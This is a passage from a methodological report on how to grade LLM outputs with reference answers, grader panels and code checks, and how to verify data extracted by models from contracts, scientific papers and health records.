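Without a reference answer, model graders tend to agree with experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves, according to research that Nagl reviews. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding one reference raised average agreement among 11 graders from 76.6% to 81.4%. Using five references instead of one raised accuracy by less than a point.

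Graders with references are often too strict, because the reference rarely covers every good answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model checked answers to legal questions against official answers and agreed with people 88.3% of the time. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in 624 answers, with 66 graded too strictly and 5 too leniently. Most of the overly strict grades occurred where the references were incomplete.

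Independent facts can help fill those gaps. The same study included 26 answers that the reference-based labels had marked wrong but human annotators judged correct. Graders with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while graders with retrieved facts gave them averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

For professional work, the prompt should present the reference as one acceptable answer, and the criteria should include any facts every answer must get right. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, includes a simple test of whether the grader uses the reference sensibly. The grader also scores the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. If the last two score well, something is wrong with the grader.

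### Accuracy, bias and cost

ProfBench compares more than 40 graders on about 3,500 verdicts. Wang and colleagues measured each grader's accuracy by macro F1 against experts' verdicts. They also measured whether the grader favoured any of the three models that wrote the reports. For each model, they took the share of criteria that the grader marked as met and subtracted the share that experts marked as met. The bias index is the gap between the highest and lowest results, and a grader's overall score is its macro F1 minus this index.

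| Grader | Macro F1 | Bias index | Overall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 1.0 | 78.2 | $41.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 78.4 | 0.3 | 78.1 | $7.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed effort | 78.7 | 0.5 | 78.2 | $0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 78.4 | 3.0 | 75.4 | $0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 0.9 | 75.4 | $11.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9 | 13.8 | 54.1 | $0.56 |

The open model gpt-oss-120b matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at less than 2% of the cost. It used high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and questions of style, and low effort for everything else. High effort throughout lowered the overall score because it increased the bias. Wang and colleagues chose this mix of effort levels after seeing the results on the same data, so its score is probably slightly too high. GPT-4.1 nano cost nearly as much as gpt-oss-120b and performed far worse.

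The bias index suits a leaderboard, where giving every model the same amount of extra credit doesn't change the ranking. It doesn't measure false credit, so GPT-4.1 has a low index even though it marked about 5 percentage points more criteria as met than experts did for each of the three models. This is a problem for a firm that uses a grader to approve memos, because the grader could approve memos that don't meet the criteria.

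Experts agreed with each other on ProfBench's criteria with a kappa of 0.91, well above even the best of these graders. Newer models seem to have closed much of this gap, at least on clear criteria. On Peng and colleagues' research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 94.7% across met and unmet criteria, about the same as the human annotators. But the researchers had first removed ambiguous criteria, which are common in professional work.

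Fine-tuning, or further training on graded examples, works best when the same criteria come up repeatedly. In one chemistry dataset, more than a thousand student answers share 27 criteria. In the *Autorubric* experiments, Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct verdict 78.0% of the time, or 80.7% with five graded examples in its prompt. A much smaller model that the dataset's creators had fine-tuned reached 86.8%. A law firm whose criteria change with every contract would have little to train on. Fine-tuned graders also go out of date, as Prometheus did in the RAND study.

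A newer alternative is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch found that one such model, Jev, was significantly more accurate than inexpensive general models in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. Jev graded everything for six cents, while the general models cost $1.84 to $20.59. But it can't quote the evidence for a verdict, so it is a poor choice for work that someone may contest.

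### One model or a panel

A panel of graders needs a rule for combining verdicts. Autorubric supports majority, weighted, unanimous and any-vote rules. A weighted vote can give more influence to graders with better records. To see how the others differ, suppose three graders each independently give the wrong verdict on 10% of criteria.

| The panel marks a criterion as met if | False credit | Wrongly marked "not met" |
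|---|---|---|
| At least two graders do | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any one does | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring unanimity makes sense if false credit is dangerous and a person can review the rejections. If a criterion describes a dangerous error, the any-vote rule is more cautious, because one grader is enough to trigger the penalty.

Real graders are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

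effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. More graders with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

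The best single grader matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the best grader was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Someone without labelled examples wouldn't have known which to choose, so a panel has some value as a hedge.

Adding a weak grader can make a panel worse than its best member. In the Autorubric experiments, Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct label 60.4% of the time on its own. A majority vote between it and two weaker models, one of which scored 19.4%, was correct 57.1% of the time.

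The results for legal work are more encouraging. *GPBam* cites a study of German law exams in which pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. The gain depended on giving the graders the full context. Errors may also overlap less on complicated tasks. On Peng and colleagues' research reports, three leading models shared an average of only 16% of their errors, though that is still more than chance would produce. If the figure is shared errors as a proportion of all errors either model made, independent graders with similar error rates would share about 4%.

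Agreement within a panel can also hide a legitimate disagreement between experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Three leading models agreed with each other much more closely than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. One examiner consistently read the marking rules differently from the other two, and none of the models reproduced that reading.

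Calling one model repeatedly is simpler than using a panel of different models, but it only reduces random variation. Peng and colleagues found little further gain after three to five votes. A panel may also reduce self-preference. For most projects, it makes sense to start with the single grader that does best on expert-labelled examples and add others only if the panel does better on the same examples.

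### Tools and plain code

A grader can't check some criteria just by reading the output. To check the debt-to-equity ratio in a financial report, it has to open the accounts and do a calculation. To check whether a later court has overturned a cited case, it has to search.

Ordinary software can collect the evidence before the model grades the output. In SaaSBench, software puts a list of files, a server's response or a screenshot into the prompt, so repeated gradings of the same output can use the same evidence. Alternatively, the model can choose which files to open, what to calculate and what to search for. This is more useful when nobody knows in advance where the evidence will be, but two runs may find different pages and reach different verdicts. The grader should therefore save the pages it used and the calculations it ran, so a person can repeat the check.

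Plain code should replace the model wherever a rule fully settles the question. Code can check word limits, required headings, column totals, and whether a quotation appears in the source. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. It should also add up the points, since a model can get the total wrong even when all its verdicts are right.

Code is bad at checking what a passage means. A search for "one month's fees" would pass a review that says "liability is not limited to one month's fees" and fail one that says "four weeks of charges". Many criteria need both a model to read the text and code to do the calculation. To check a debt-to-equity ratio, a model can find the two figures in the accounts and the ratio in the report, and code can then do the division and compare the results. If the verdict is wrong, a person can see whether the model picked the wrong figures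 or the formula was wrong.

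## Turning messy documents into records and checking each field

Having a model read and code calculate also suits an autograder's second job, checking extracted data. Suppose a company has 2,000 supply contracts and wants to know which suppliers can cancel if it changes hands, and how much notice they must give. A typical pipeline for this invented case has eight steps:

1. Software parses each file, turning a PDF or scan into text and tables.
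2. It cuts the text into short passages and labels each one, for example P47.
3. Lawyers define the fields to extract, such as "notice period in days".
4. A model fills in a record for each contract in a fixed format.
5. The model gives the label of the passage behind each value, so that "30 days" points to P47.
6. Code runs rule checks, such as whether the contract ends after it begins.
7. A second model compares each field with the contract.
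8. A lawyer reviews the fields that failed a check.

### From the file to the fields

Parsing errors are hard to fix later because every other step works from the parsed text. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark of forms and receipts, warns that a stronger language model can't recover what parsing lost, and that a low average error rate can hide errors in the values that matter. If a scanner misreads one character in a thousand, the text is 99.9% accurate, but that one error may turn 30 days into 80. A parser can also read every character correctly but lose the link between a number and its row.

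Some parsing problems are easy to fix once someone looks at the parsed text. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), a study at the German central bank, found that stray characters, often from checkboxes, made models repeat themselves and produce broken records. Cleaning the text solved this. Budget PDFs from the Indian state of Karnataka often stored the local language as the wrong characters and relied on a special font to display it properly. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025), Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues therefore had the model read an image of each page instead.

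The passages should be short enough for a person to check quickly. For a database of plastic-recycling experiments, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, 2026) used passages of about ten sentences and kept the rows and columns of tables intact. They left out graphs and figures, which text-recognition software often misreads when they contain chemical notation. Any experiment that a paper reports only in a graph is therefore lost before extraction starts.

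A schema lists each field's name, data type and plain-language description. The description matters most because vague fields cause disagreement, just as vague criteria do. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, point out that "manufacturer" could mean a company's full name, its short name or both. "Document date" caused similar trouble in *RegExtract* (2026), a benchmark of regulations on PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals), because it could mean the date of the document or of the meeting about it.

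Each field also needs a way to record that the source gives no value. If a maintenance report says that a motor overheated but not why, Megahed and colleagues want the cause recorded as unknown, even if a cooling failure seems likely. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) counts omissions, where the record lacks a value given in the source, separately from inventions, which put false information into the database by adding a value the source doesn't contain. Its schemas also state how to compare each field with a correct answer. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ by 0.1%, and names need only mean the same thing.

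### A valid format says nothing about truth

Model providers can force an output to fit a schema by blocking, at each step of writing, any text that would break it. A number field then always contains a number, but the number can still be wrong. An output that gives a notice period of 90 days fits the schema even if the period in the contract is 30 days.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between valid format and correct values. GPT-5.4's records passed the format check 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of the records had every value right. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the key had "American", and a correct list in a different order lost points. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. A fairer test would narrow the gap,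 but some errors were real, such as a record that called someone an "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist".

Accuracy depends heavily on the documents. Megahed and colleagues tested two small, cheap models on short car-recall notices, and human reviewers judged the extracted field fully correct in 98.6% of 720 ratings. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells one of the systems they tested, built the synthetic documents in *ExtractBench Pro* to be difficult for the best systems. No system, including coding agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extracted more than 61% of them without an error. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how well its system will handle a firm's own contracts.

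Forcing the format can even make extraction less reliable when the schema is complicated. When Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from late 2025, it cut the share of attempts that produced a valid record from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected a 31-field schema for CVs. That schema had worked in 26 of 42 attempts when it was only part of the prompt. Systems have since become more dependable. In a separate benchmark from July, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), the systems tested returned a result for 82% to 100% of 370 documents, though size limits still caused many of the failures.

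Splitting extraction into steps helps with long documents. When Piccioli and colleagues extracted records from Italian tax-court judgments, a single pass did poorly on long judgments with several legal questions. They therefore had the model first list the questions in a judgment, then made a separate call to fill in the details of each one.

Older extraction software, which follows hand-written rules, tends to fail more obviously than language models do. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), the rule-based extractor returned nothing when it failed, whereas the language models returned plausible wrong values, which people probably won't notice.

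### Finding the passage behind a value

The simplest way to get provenance is to ask the model which passages it used. The model may cite the wrong passage, and a reviewer who can't find the value there has to read the whole document. Journalists working on California police records face this problem in more than 3,500 cases, and a single file can run to 35 pages.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) counts a set of sentences as the provenance of an answer only if the model that gave the answer gives it again when asked the same question with those sentences alone. When models simply named their sources, the sentences they cited passed this test 74% of the time for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may cite more reliably.

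Their program, BLIP, searches for sentences that do pass:

1. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they resemble the question and answer.
2. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the original answer comes back. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a faster search by halving.
3. It deletes sentences from those blocks, singly or in batches, and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged.
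4. It stops when removing any remaining sentence would change the answer.

The remaining text averaged 3% to 11% of the document, depending on the dataset. The search cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question.

BLIP's sentences reproduce the answer 100% of the time, but only because the program rejects sentences that don't. The figure also depends on a model's judgment of whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In a separate test, models judged this correctly about 94% of the time. Questions about tables provide stronger evidence because the correct supporting rows were known. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions, compared with 58% to 83% when models named the rows themselves. In a small study, eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search.

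None of this guarantees that the answer is correct. A model asked when a paper came out might take the year from another work in the reference list, and that entry would lead to the same wrong answer. But a person who sees the entry will spot the mistake at once.

The test also works badly for some questions. If a model averages the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone gives the same answer but doesn't support it. Fields marked "unknown" have a similar problem, because a blank page would also produce "unknown". No single passage can show that a contract has no cancellation clause, so a checker has to search the whole contract.

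### Checks that need no answer key

Many documents contain facts that must agree with one another. In Karnataka's accounts, spending lines must add up to the subtotal above them, and some subtotals appear in two tables and must match. Aggarwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract data from seven volumes (1,054 pages). They had no correct version to compare the results against, so they used these checks, and the results passed 1,952 of 2,311 (84%).

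The pass rate was 80% for the addition checks and 96% for the matching checks. A gap like this is expected, because one wrong line can make a whole sum fail. If ten lines are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the sum will be right only 82% of the time. An 80% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the numbers are wrong.

Failed checks also show reviewers where to look for errors. One failure on page 3 affected two of the four columns, the budget and the revised estimate for 2019–20, so a reviewer could start with those columns.

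Extracted amounts can add up correctly and still be wrong. If the model swaps two amounts between headings, the total doesn't change. If it calculates a subtotal instead of copying it from the page, the check only compares the model's numbers with each other, not with the document. The extraction instructions should therefore require the model to copy totals as printed and leave the addition to code.

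Some fields are tied together by a formula. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, extract data on a type of solar cell whose efficiency, under standard light, must satisfy

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor (%) / 100

with current density in milliamps per square centimetre and voltage in volts. The fill factor describes how close a cell's maximum power comes to the product of its highest current and highest voltage. The pipeline discards a record if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. In this invented example, a model has combined cell B's voltage with cell A's other values.

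| | Current density | Voltage | Fill factor | Reported efficiency | Calculated efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 24.0 | 1.10 | 78 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Cell B | 24.5 | 1.15 | 80 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Mixed record | 24.0 | 1.15 | 78 | 20.6 | 21.5 |

Each number in the mixed record is realistic and appears in the paper, but checking the numbers against the formula reveals the error. This check would miss a wrong material or processing temperature, because neither is in the formula.

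The formula holds for 99.6% of the model-extracted records, compared with 82.2% of those in an older, hand-compiled database. This isn't a fair comparison of accuracy, because the pipeline had already removed model-extracted records that failed, and some of the hand-compiled entries are averages over several cells, which need not satisfy the formula even if every number is correct. But people do make the same kind of mistake. When 13 specialists annotated papers for the project, all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. They often disagreed because it was unclear which figures belonged to which cell.

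Shabih and colleagues also search the PDF for each extracted number and delete any they can't find. The search allows for different formats, so an efficiency of 21.3% counts as present if the paper gives 21%, 21.30 or 0.213. This catches invented numbers but not mixed records. It also works only for values the model copies. The plastic-recycling model had to calculate some masses from percentages, so a search like this would have deleted correct results.

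Code can convert every value to a standard unit and flag a mismatch, such as a time in a voltage field. A reading of 548 millivolts recorded as 548 volts would pass this check because both are voltages, so catching the error requires a range limit. The solar-cell pipeline rejects voltages of 1.56 volts or more and efficiencies of 27.5% or more. The efficiency limit will need to be raised as cells improve, or the pipeline will discard valid records.

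Dates have a natural order too. A patient can't leave hospital before arriving, and a contract shouldn't end before it starts. But a contract can take effect before anyone signs it, so a rule about signature dates should flag the record for review rather than delete it.

Independent data is an even better check. The satellite study compared extracted test records with the original measurement files. One model, Qwen-plus, got about 99% of its facts right but failed one of the nine comparisons.

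### One model extracts, another audits

Most fields aren't covered by a formula, so a person or a model has to compare them with the source. bin Javaid and colleagues used a second model for this. Their database covers experiments that break down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles, into chemicals that manufacturers can reuse. GPT-5.6 Luna read 1,026 papers for $8.63 and recorded 12 fields per experiment, including the catalyst, the solvent, the temperature, three masses and the yield. After filtering, 3,942 records from 561 papers remained.

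The auditor was a different model, gpt-oss-120b. For each record, it compared the fields with the full text of the paper and wrote a short critique citing labelled passages. It accepted 67.5% of the records as written, proposed corrections to 30.5% and rejected 2.0%.

Requiring the extractor to cite its source passages seemed to make it more accurate. On 295 experiments that people had already catalogued, its F1 score rose from about 0.716 to 0.780. F1 here combines the share of extracted records that were right with the share of catalogued experiments that were found. With only three runs of each version, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079). Citations are worth requiring anyway, because reviewers need them.

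The extractor typically erred by mixing two experiments into one plausible record. For example, a paper might report one run with 0.1 g of catalyst for two hours and a yield of 62%, and another with 0.2 g for three hours and a yield of 81%. A record with 0.2 g, two hours and 62% describes an experiment that never happened. Searching the paper for each value separately would miss this error, because all three values appear there. The auditor most often corrected catalyst mass (508 corrections) and solvent mass (327). Chemists often state the masses once in the methods section and then give only ratios in the results table, so a model that loses track of the methods section gets the amounts wrong.

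Comparing records with a reference set doesn't reliably catch this error either. The researchers built a string-matching program that scored ten fields from 0 (a match) to 1 (completely different) and accepted a record if the average was below 0.30. The mixed record has one wrong field, so its average is at most 0.10 and it passes. A record with two completely wrong fields would also pass, with an average of 0.20. A stricter threshold would catch more mixed records, but the program was already rejecting valid records that used a different name for a chemical.

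The available physical rule was also a weak check. A reaction's yield can't exceed its conversion, the share of the plastic that reacted. Only 28 of 1,423 records broke this rule, but most mixed records would satisfy it too, because it sets only an upper limit.

### The auditor's own errors

The auditor agreed with human evaluation on 96 of 112 reviewed records, or 85.7%. By design, the sample overrepresented difficult cases, with all 51 records on which the auditor and the string matcher disagreed and all 12 that both flagged, but only 49 of the 233 that both accepted. The reviewers confirmed all 49. If the other 184 were also correct, the auditor's agreement with people would be about 95% across all 296 records.

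It was much less reliable when it flagged a record. The auditor was right in 43 of the 51 disagreements, which leaves only 4 correct verdicts and 8 false alarms among the 12 records that both had flagged. Reviewers also checked 120 of its proposed corrections to individual fields. Of these, 59 fixed a real error, 57 replaced one acceptable version with another, and 4 were wrong. The 67.5% acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure accuracy, since many of the flagged records may be fine. For the same reason, the researchers published the corrections separately instead of applying them automatically.

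The auditor won 43 of its 51 disagreements with the string matcher, but much of that advantage may come from gaps in the reference set rather than skill at catching mixed experiments. The study's counts imply that 34 of the 51 involved records with no counterpart in the set, and the string matcher had to reject those records whether or not they were accurate.

The auditor can't detect an experiment that the extractor missed, because it checks only the extracted records. Finding missed experiments requires going through the paper separately, listing its experiments, and comparing that list with the records. The validation also covered only one of the three main recycling reactions in the database. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share some errors.

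About 3.5% of the extractor's 14,098 citations pointed to passages that didn't exist, mainly because the extractor had copied labels from the example in its prompt. Code can catch this by checking that each label exists in the paper.

Repeating the extraction is another way to find doubtful fields. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had seven models extract data from 18 biochemistry papers five times each. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right every time, 19.2% changed between right and wrong, and 4.4% were wrong every time. As with repeated grading, repetition finds only the values that change between runs. A majority vote across the models would not have helped on some items, because nearly all the models got them wrong.

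The human reviewer should see the doubtful fields first, with the evidence beside them. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports on endometriosis, rule checks and each field's sensitivity determine what the reviewer sees first, and the reviewer can jump from a field to the relevant text in the report. With a similar tool, a lawyer could compare "30 days" with passage P47 in a few seconds.

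### Checking a report claim by claim

The same approach works for prose if someone first splits it into claims that can be checked separately. Consider this sentence from an invented due-diligence memo: "The supplier can cancel on 30 days' notice if the company changes hands, which is the most serious risk in the deal." It contains three claims:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The supplier can cancel if the company changes hands | Find the clause in the contract |
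| If the company changes hands, the notice period is 30 days | Compare the number with the same clause |
| This is the most serious risk in the deal | Ask an expert, since no passage can settle it |

*AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) automates this for technical papers. A model breaks the paper into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the algorithm, ran on, IBM's Heron processor). It labels the kind of evidence behind each one, from an experimental measurement down to a bare assertion, and checks whether the rest of the paper supports the statement. It then looks at other sources. It checks whether any work the paper cites for a claim supports that claim, and gives less weight to sources with overlapping authors or institutions.

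The researchers tried this on a paper claiming that a quantum computer had solved certain optimisation problems faster than conventional methods. Of 20 claims, the system rated 6 as fully supported, 8 as partly supported, 3 as overstated and 3 as neutral or descriptive. The abstract, for example, projected an improvement of "several orders of magnitude" without supporting analysis. An 80-fold speed-up was a single outlier, and the typical speed-up was about five- to sevenfold. Four supporting papers shared at least four of their six authors with the original, so their agreement was weak confirmation.

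The most damaging finding was that the paper's quantum timings left out about 2 seconds spent preparing the program for the machine. The reported runs took 0.2 to 2.2 seconds, and including the preparation time would largely eliminate the advantage. The reported times may be accurate as defined, so checking them against the paper's own data would not have revealed the problem. The system found it by comparing how time was measured for the two sides. This was one demonstration, run by people with no expertise in quantum computing, so it is weak evidence of how often the system's verdicts are right.

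Claim-by-claim checking can't detect omissions, such as a cancellation clause that the memo never mentions. To catch these, the checker also has to list the important clauses in the contracts and look for each one in the memo. That list is in effect a rubric, and an expert still has to decide what belongs on it.

A memo can also give facts the wrong weight. Every sentence might be correct, yet the memo spends three pages on office leases and one line on the supplier's right to cancel. Scoring by the number of supported claims makes this worse, because each trivial fact about the leases adds as much to the score as the right to cancel. It helps to have experts decide how many points each fact is worth, and to have someone who knows the business judge the memo as a whole.

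If the memo's author worked from an early draft of the contract, every claim may match its source and still be false about the signed contract. Before checking any claims, a reviewer should confirm that each document is the final version and that none is missing.

Splitting the text into claims can introduce errors. Suppose the contract lets the supplier cancel after a sale unless the supplier has approved the buyer. If the exception ends up in a separate claim, "the supplier can cancel after a sale" looks like an overstatement even though the memo was accurate. Each claim therefore has to keep its conditions. Graders also need to check the reasoning between claims, because a memo can state the notice period and the date of the sale correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about when supplies might stop.

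## Deciding whether a whole extracted dataset can be used

Whether the extracted table is good enough depends on the question the company wants to answer with it. Suppose that, after the checks, 97% of the notice periods from the 2,000 supply contracts are right. The 60 errors may hardly matter if they are scattered at random. But if 40 of them come from the 100 oldest contracts, which are poor scans, then 40% of the notice periods in that group are wrong, and those contracts may be with the suppliers the business depends on most.

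### How small errors change a conclusion

A dataset's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy in some fields. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a model filled in two cardiology registries from hospital records. It was right 96% of the time on the simplest questions and 62% on the most ambiguous. A study that relied on the most ambiguous questions would be using data that was 62% accurate.

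Errors can also concentrate in one group of patients. Estevez, Benedum and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data*, give the example of a model that identifies patients whose cancer has spread. It finds over 90% of them and correctly rules out over 90% of the rest, but its positive results are wrong more often for Black patients than for white patients. This didn't affect the survival estimates in their example, but it easily could have. Patients whose cancer hasn't spread usually live longer, so including them by mistake would make Black patients' survival look better than it is.

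Errors spread evenly over all patients also distort a study's results, because they put some patients in the wrong comparison group. In *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, Sondhi (2026) simulated studies of 1,500 patients. Half had a certain characteristic, and the extracted field for it was right 76% of the time. The characteristic raised the rate of an event, such as death, by 65%, but the increase estimated from the extracted data was about 28%.

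Most of the shortfall comes from patients recorded in the wrong group. Of the patients recorded as having the characteristic, 76% have it, but so do 24% of those recorded as not having it. The two groups therefore differ by 52 percentage points instead of 100, which cuts the estimated effect roughly in half. Adding more patients would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Even at this sample size, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in under 4% of the simulations.

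This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. If they are related, they can make an effect appear where none exists. For example, patients who are dying may have longer charts, which give a model more chances to find a mention of smoking.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change the conclusion in social science. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models they tested led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, usually by missing a real effect. The models' labelling accuracy explained little of the risk. The risk depended most on how close the result was to the threshold for statistical significance, and close to the threshold nearly 70% of conclusions were wrong. That figure overstates the problem, since a p-value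 that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. Newer models may also do better.

### The three parts of VALID

The most complete procedure that Sondhi knows of for testing a whole extracted dataset is VALID, which Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, designed for cancer records. It has three parts:

1. People extract the same fields from a sample of charts, and the model's accuracy on each field is set against theirs. In the applications described here, two people read each chart, which shows how well a human does on the same task.
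2. Automated checks look for contradictions and implausible patterns, both within a record and across the dataset.
3. Researchers run an analysis on the extracted data and compare the result with the same analysis on human-extracted data, or with an outside standard.

VALID comes from Flatiron Health, which supplies such datasets to researchers and drug companies. The company describes itself as an independent affiliate of the Roche Group, which makes cancer drugs (Flatiron Health, 2026).

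Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived … Dataset*, applied VALID to the records of 373,524 American patients. On test sets of 349 to 500 patients, the model's F1 score was 2.1 percentage points below the human abstractors' both for the first diagnosis and its date and for the spread of the cancer and its date. It was 0.5 points below for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. For the second part, they found that the share of patients who had received more than one course of treatment at a certain stage of the disease was 3.3 points higher than in a human-extracted dataset.

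A British version followed in November. Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Validation of Accuracy … (VALID) Framework Globally*, tested records of 13,901 patients, with 587 in the test sets. One of their checks relied on the fact that surgeons rarely remove the prostate once the cancer has spread. In the data, only 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had this operation, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later.

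For the third part, both studies compared median survival, in months, among patients who had received particular drugs for advanced disease. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Patients | Model-extracted data | Human-extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| US, hormone-blocking drugs | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| US, PARP inhibitors | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |
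| UK, hormone-blocking drugs | 44.8 (41.5–47.8) | 42.3 (38.7–47.8) |
| UK, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 (33.3–42.0) | 37.0 (33.1–44.6) |

These results are encouraging, but Flatiron produces the data, employs everyone who wrote the two studies, and chose which fields and analyses to report. Both reports are conference abstracts that give the gaps in F1 but not the scores themselves, so a model two points behind people could have an F1 of 95% or 75%.

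The test sets are also too small to measure accuracy precisely for particular groups of patients. If a group makes up a tenth of a 400-patient test set, an accuracy of 90% for that group has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Estevez, Singh and colleagues recommend separate figures for demographic groups, but neither abstract includes any.

In the British figures, a date counts as correct if it is within 30 days. Some tolerance is reasonable because notes often give only a month, but a date that counts as correct can still put events in the wrong order. Suppose a patient is diagnosed on 10 March and starts treatment on 20 March. If the model puts the diagnosis on 1 April, the date counts as correct, but treatment seems to begin before the diagnosis. Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, describes the same problem at Flatiron,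 where dates that were a few days off put events out of sequence.

The Flatiron article *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* (Hankinson, 2026) calls the American survival results "clinically interchangeable", which is too strong for the first row of the table. If the two datasets were separate samples, chance would produce a gap as large as 0.9 months less than 5% of the time, and any shared patients would probably make such a gap even less likely. The gap may come from extraction errors or from differences in which patients each dataset includes.

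Whether an error of 0.9 months matters depends on how the data are used. In a comparison of two drugs within the extracted data, both groups might be off by a similar amount, and much of the error would cancel. But Hankinson also suggests using the data as an external control arm, which means comparing patients in a drug trial with patients from the records. The estimated benefit of the drug would then be off by the full 0.9 months.

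### What a replication can and cannot show

Replication tests the combined effect of errors in several fields, which no field-by-field score can do. Some errors are harmless. Estevez, Benedum and colleagues describe a study of patients who have a certain mutation and take a certain drug. If the model wrongly records that someone took the drug but correctly records that they lack the mutation, that person is still excluded.

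*Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Benedum, Sondhi and colleagues, 2023) describes a replication, also at Flatiron, in more detail. The team used older machine-learning models to extract data from lung cancer records, then ran identical code on the model-extracted and human-extracted data. The results from the two datasets were all within 8% of each other.

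That figure understates the change in one analysis, which compared death rates in patients with and without a rare gene alteration, adjusting for other differences between them. The ratio was 0.91 in the human-extracted data and 0.97 in the model-extracted data. These are within 7% of each other, but the first means a 9% lower death rate and the second a 3% lower one, so the estimated effect was two-thirds smaller with the model-extracted data. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Two inconclusive results can easily agree, so this is a weak test of the data.

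A replication also can't detect errors that both datasets share. Benedum and colleagues took the dates of death in both datasets from the same source. Kapilivsky, Islam and colleagues warn in *Validation of a Composite Mortality End Point* (2026) that missing deaths can make survival look too long. If deaths were missing here, both datasets would overstate survival and still match. The models were also trained on the human abstractors' labels, so they may have learned the abstractors' mistakes.

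Comparing an extracted dataset with an outside source can reveal errors that two versions of the same patients' records have in common. Lhoste and colleagues compared their data with the national cancer registry. One-year survival for patients at the most advanced stage was 85.4% in their data and 84.3% in the registry, and the share of patients whose cancer had spread by diagnosis was 18.6% and 16.4%. The second gap is hard to interpret because the hospitals in the dataset may treat patients who are sicker than those in the country as a whole. Comparing two versions of the same patients' records isolates extraction errors because the patients don't differ.

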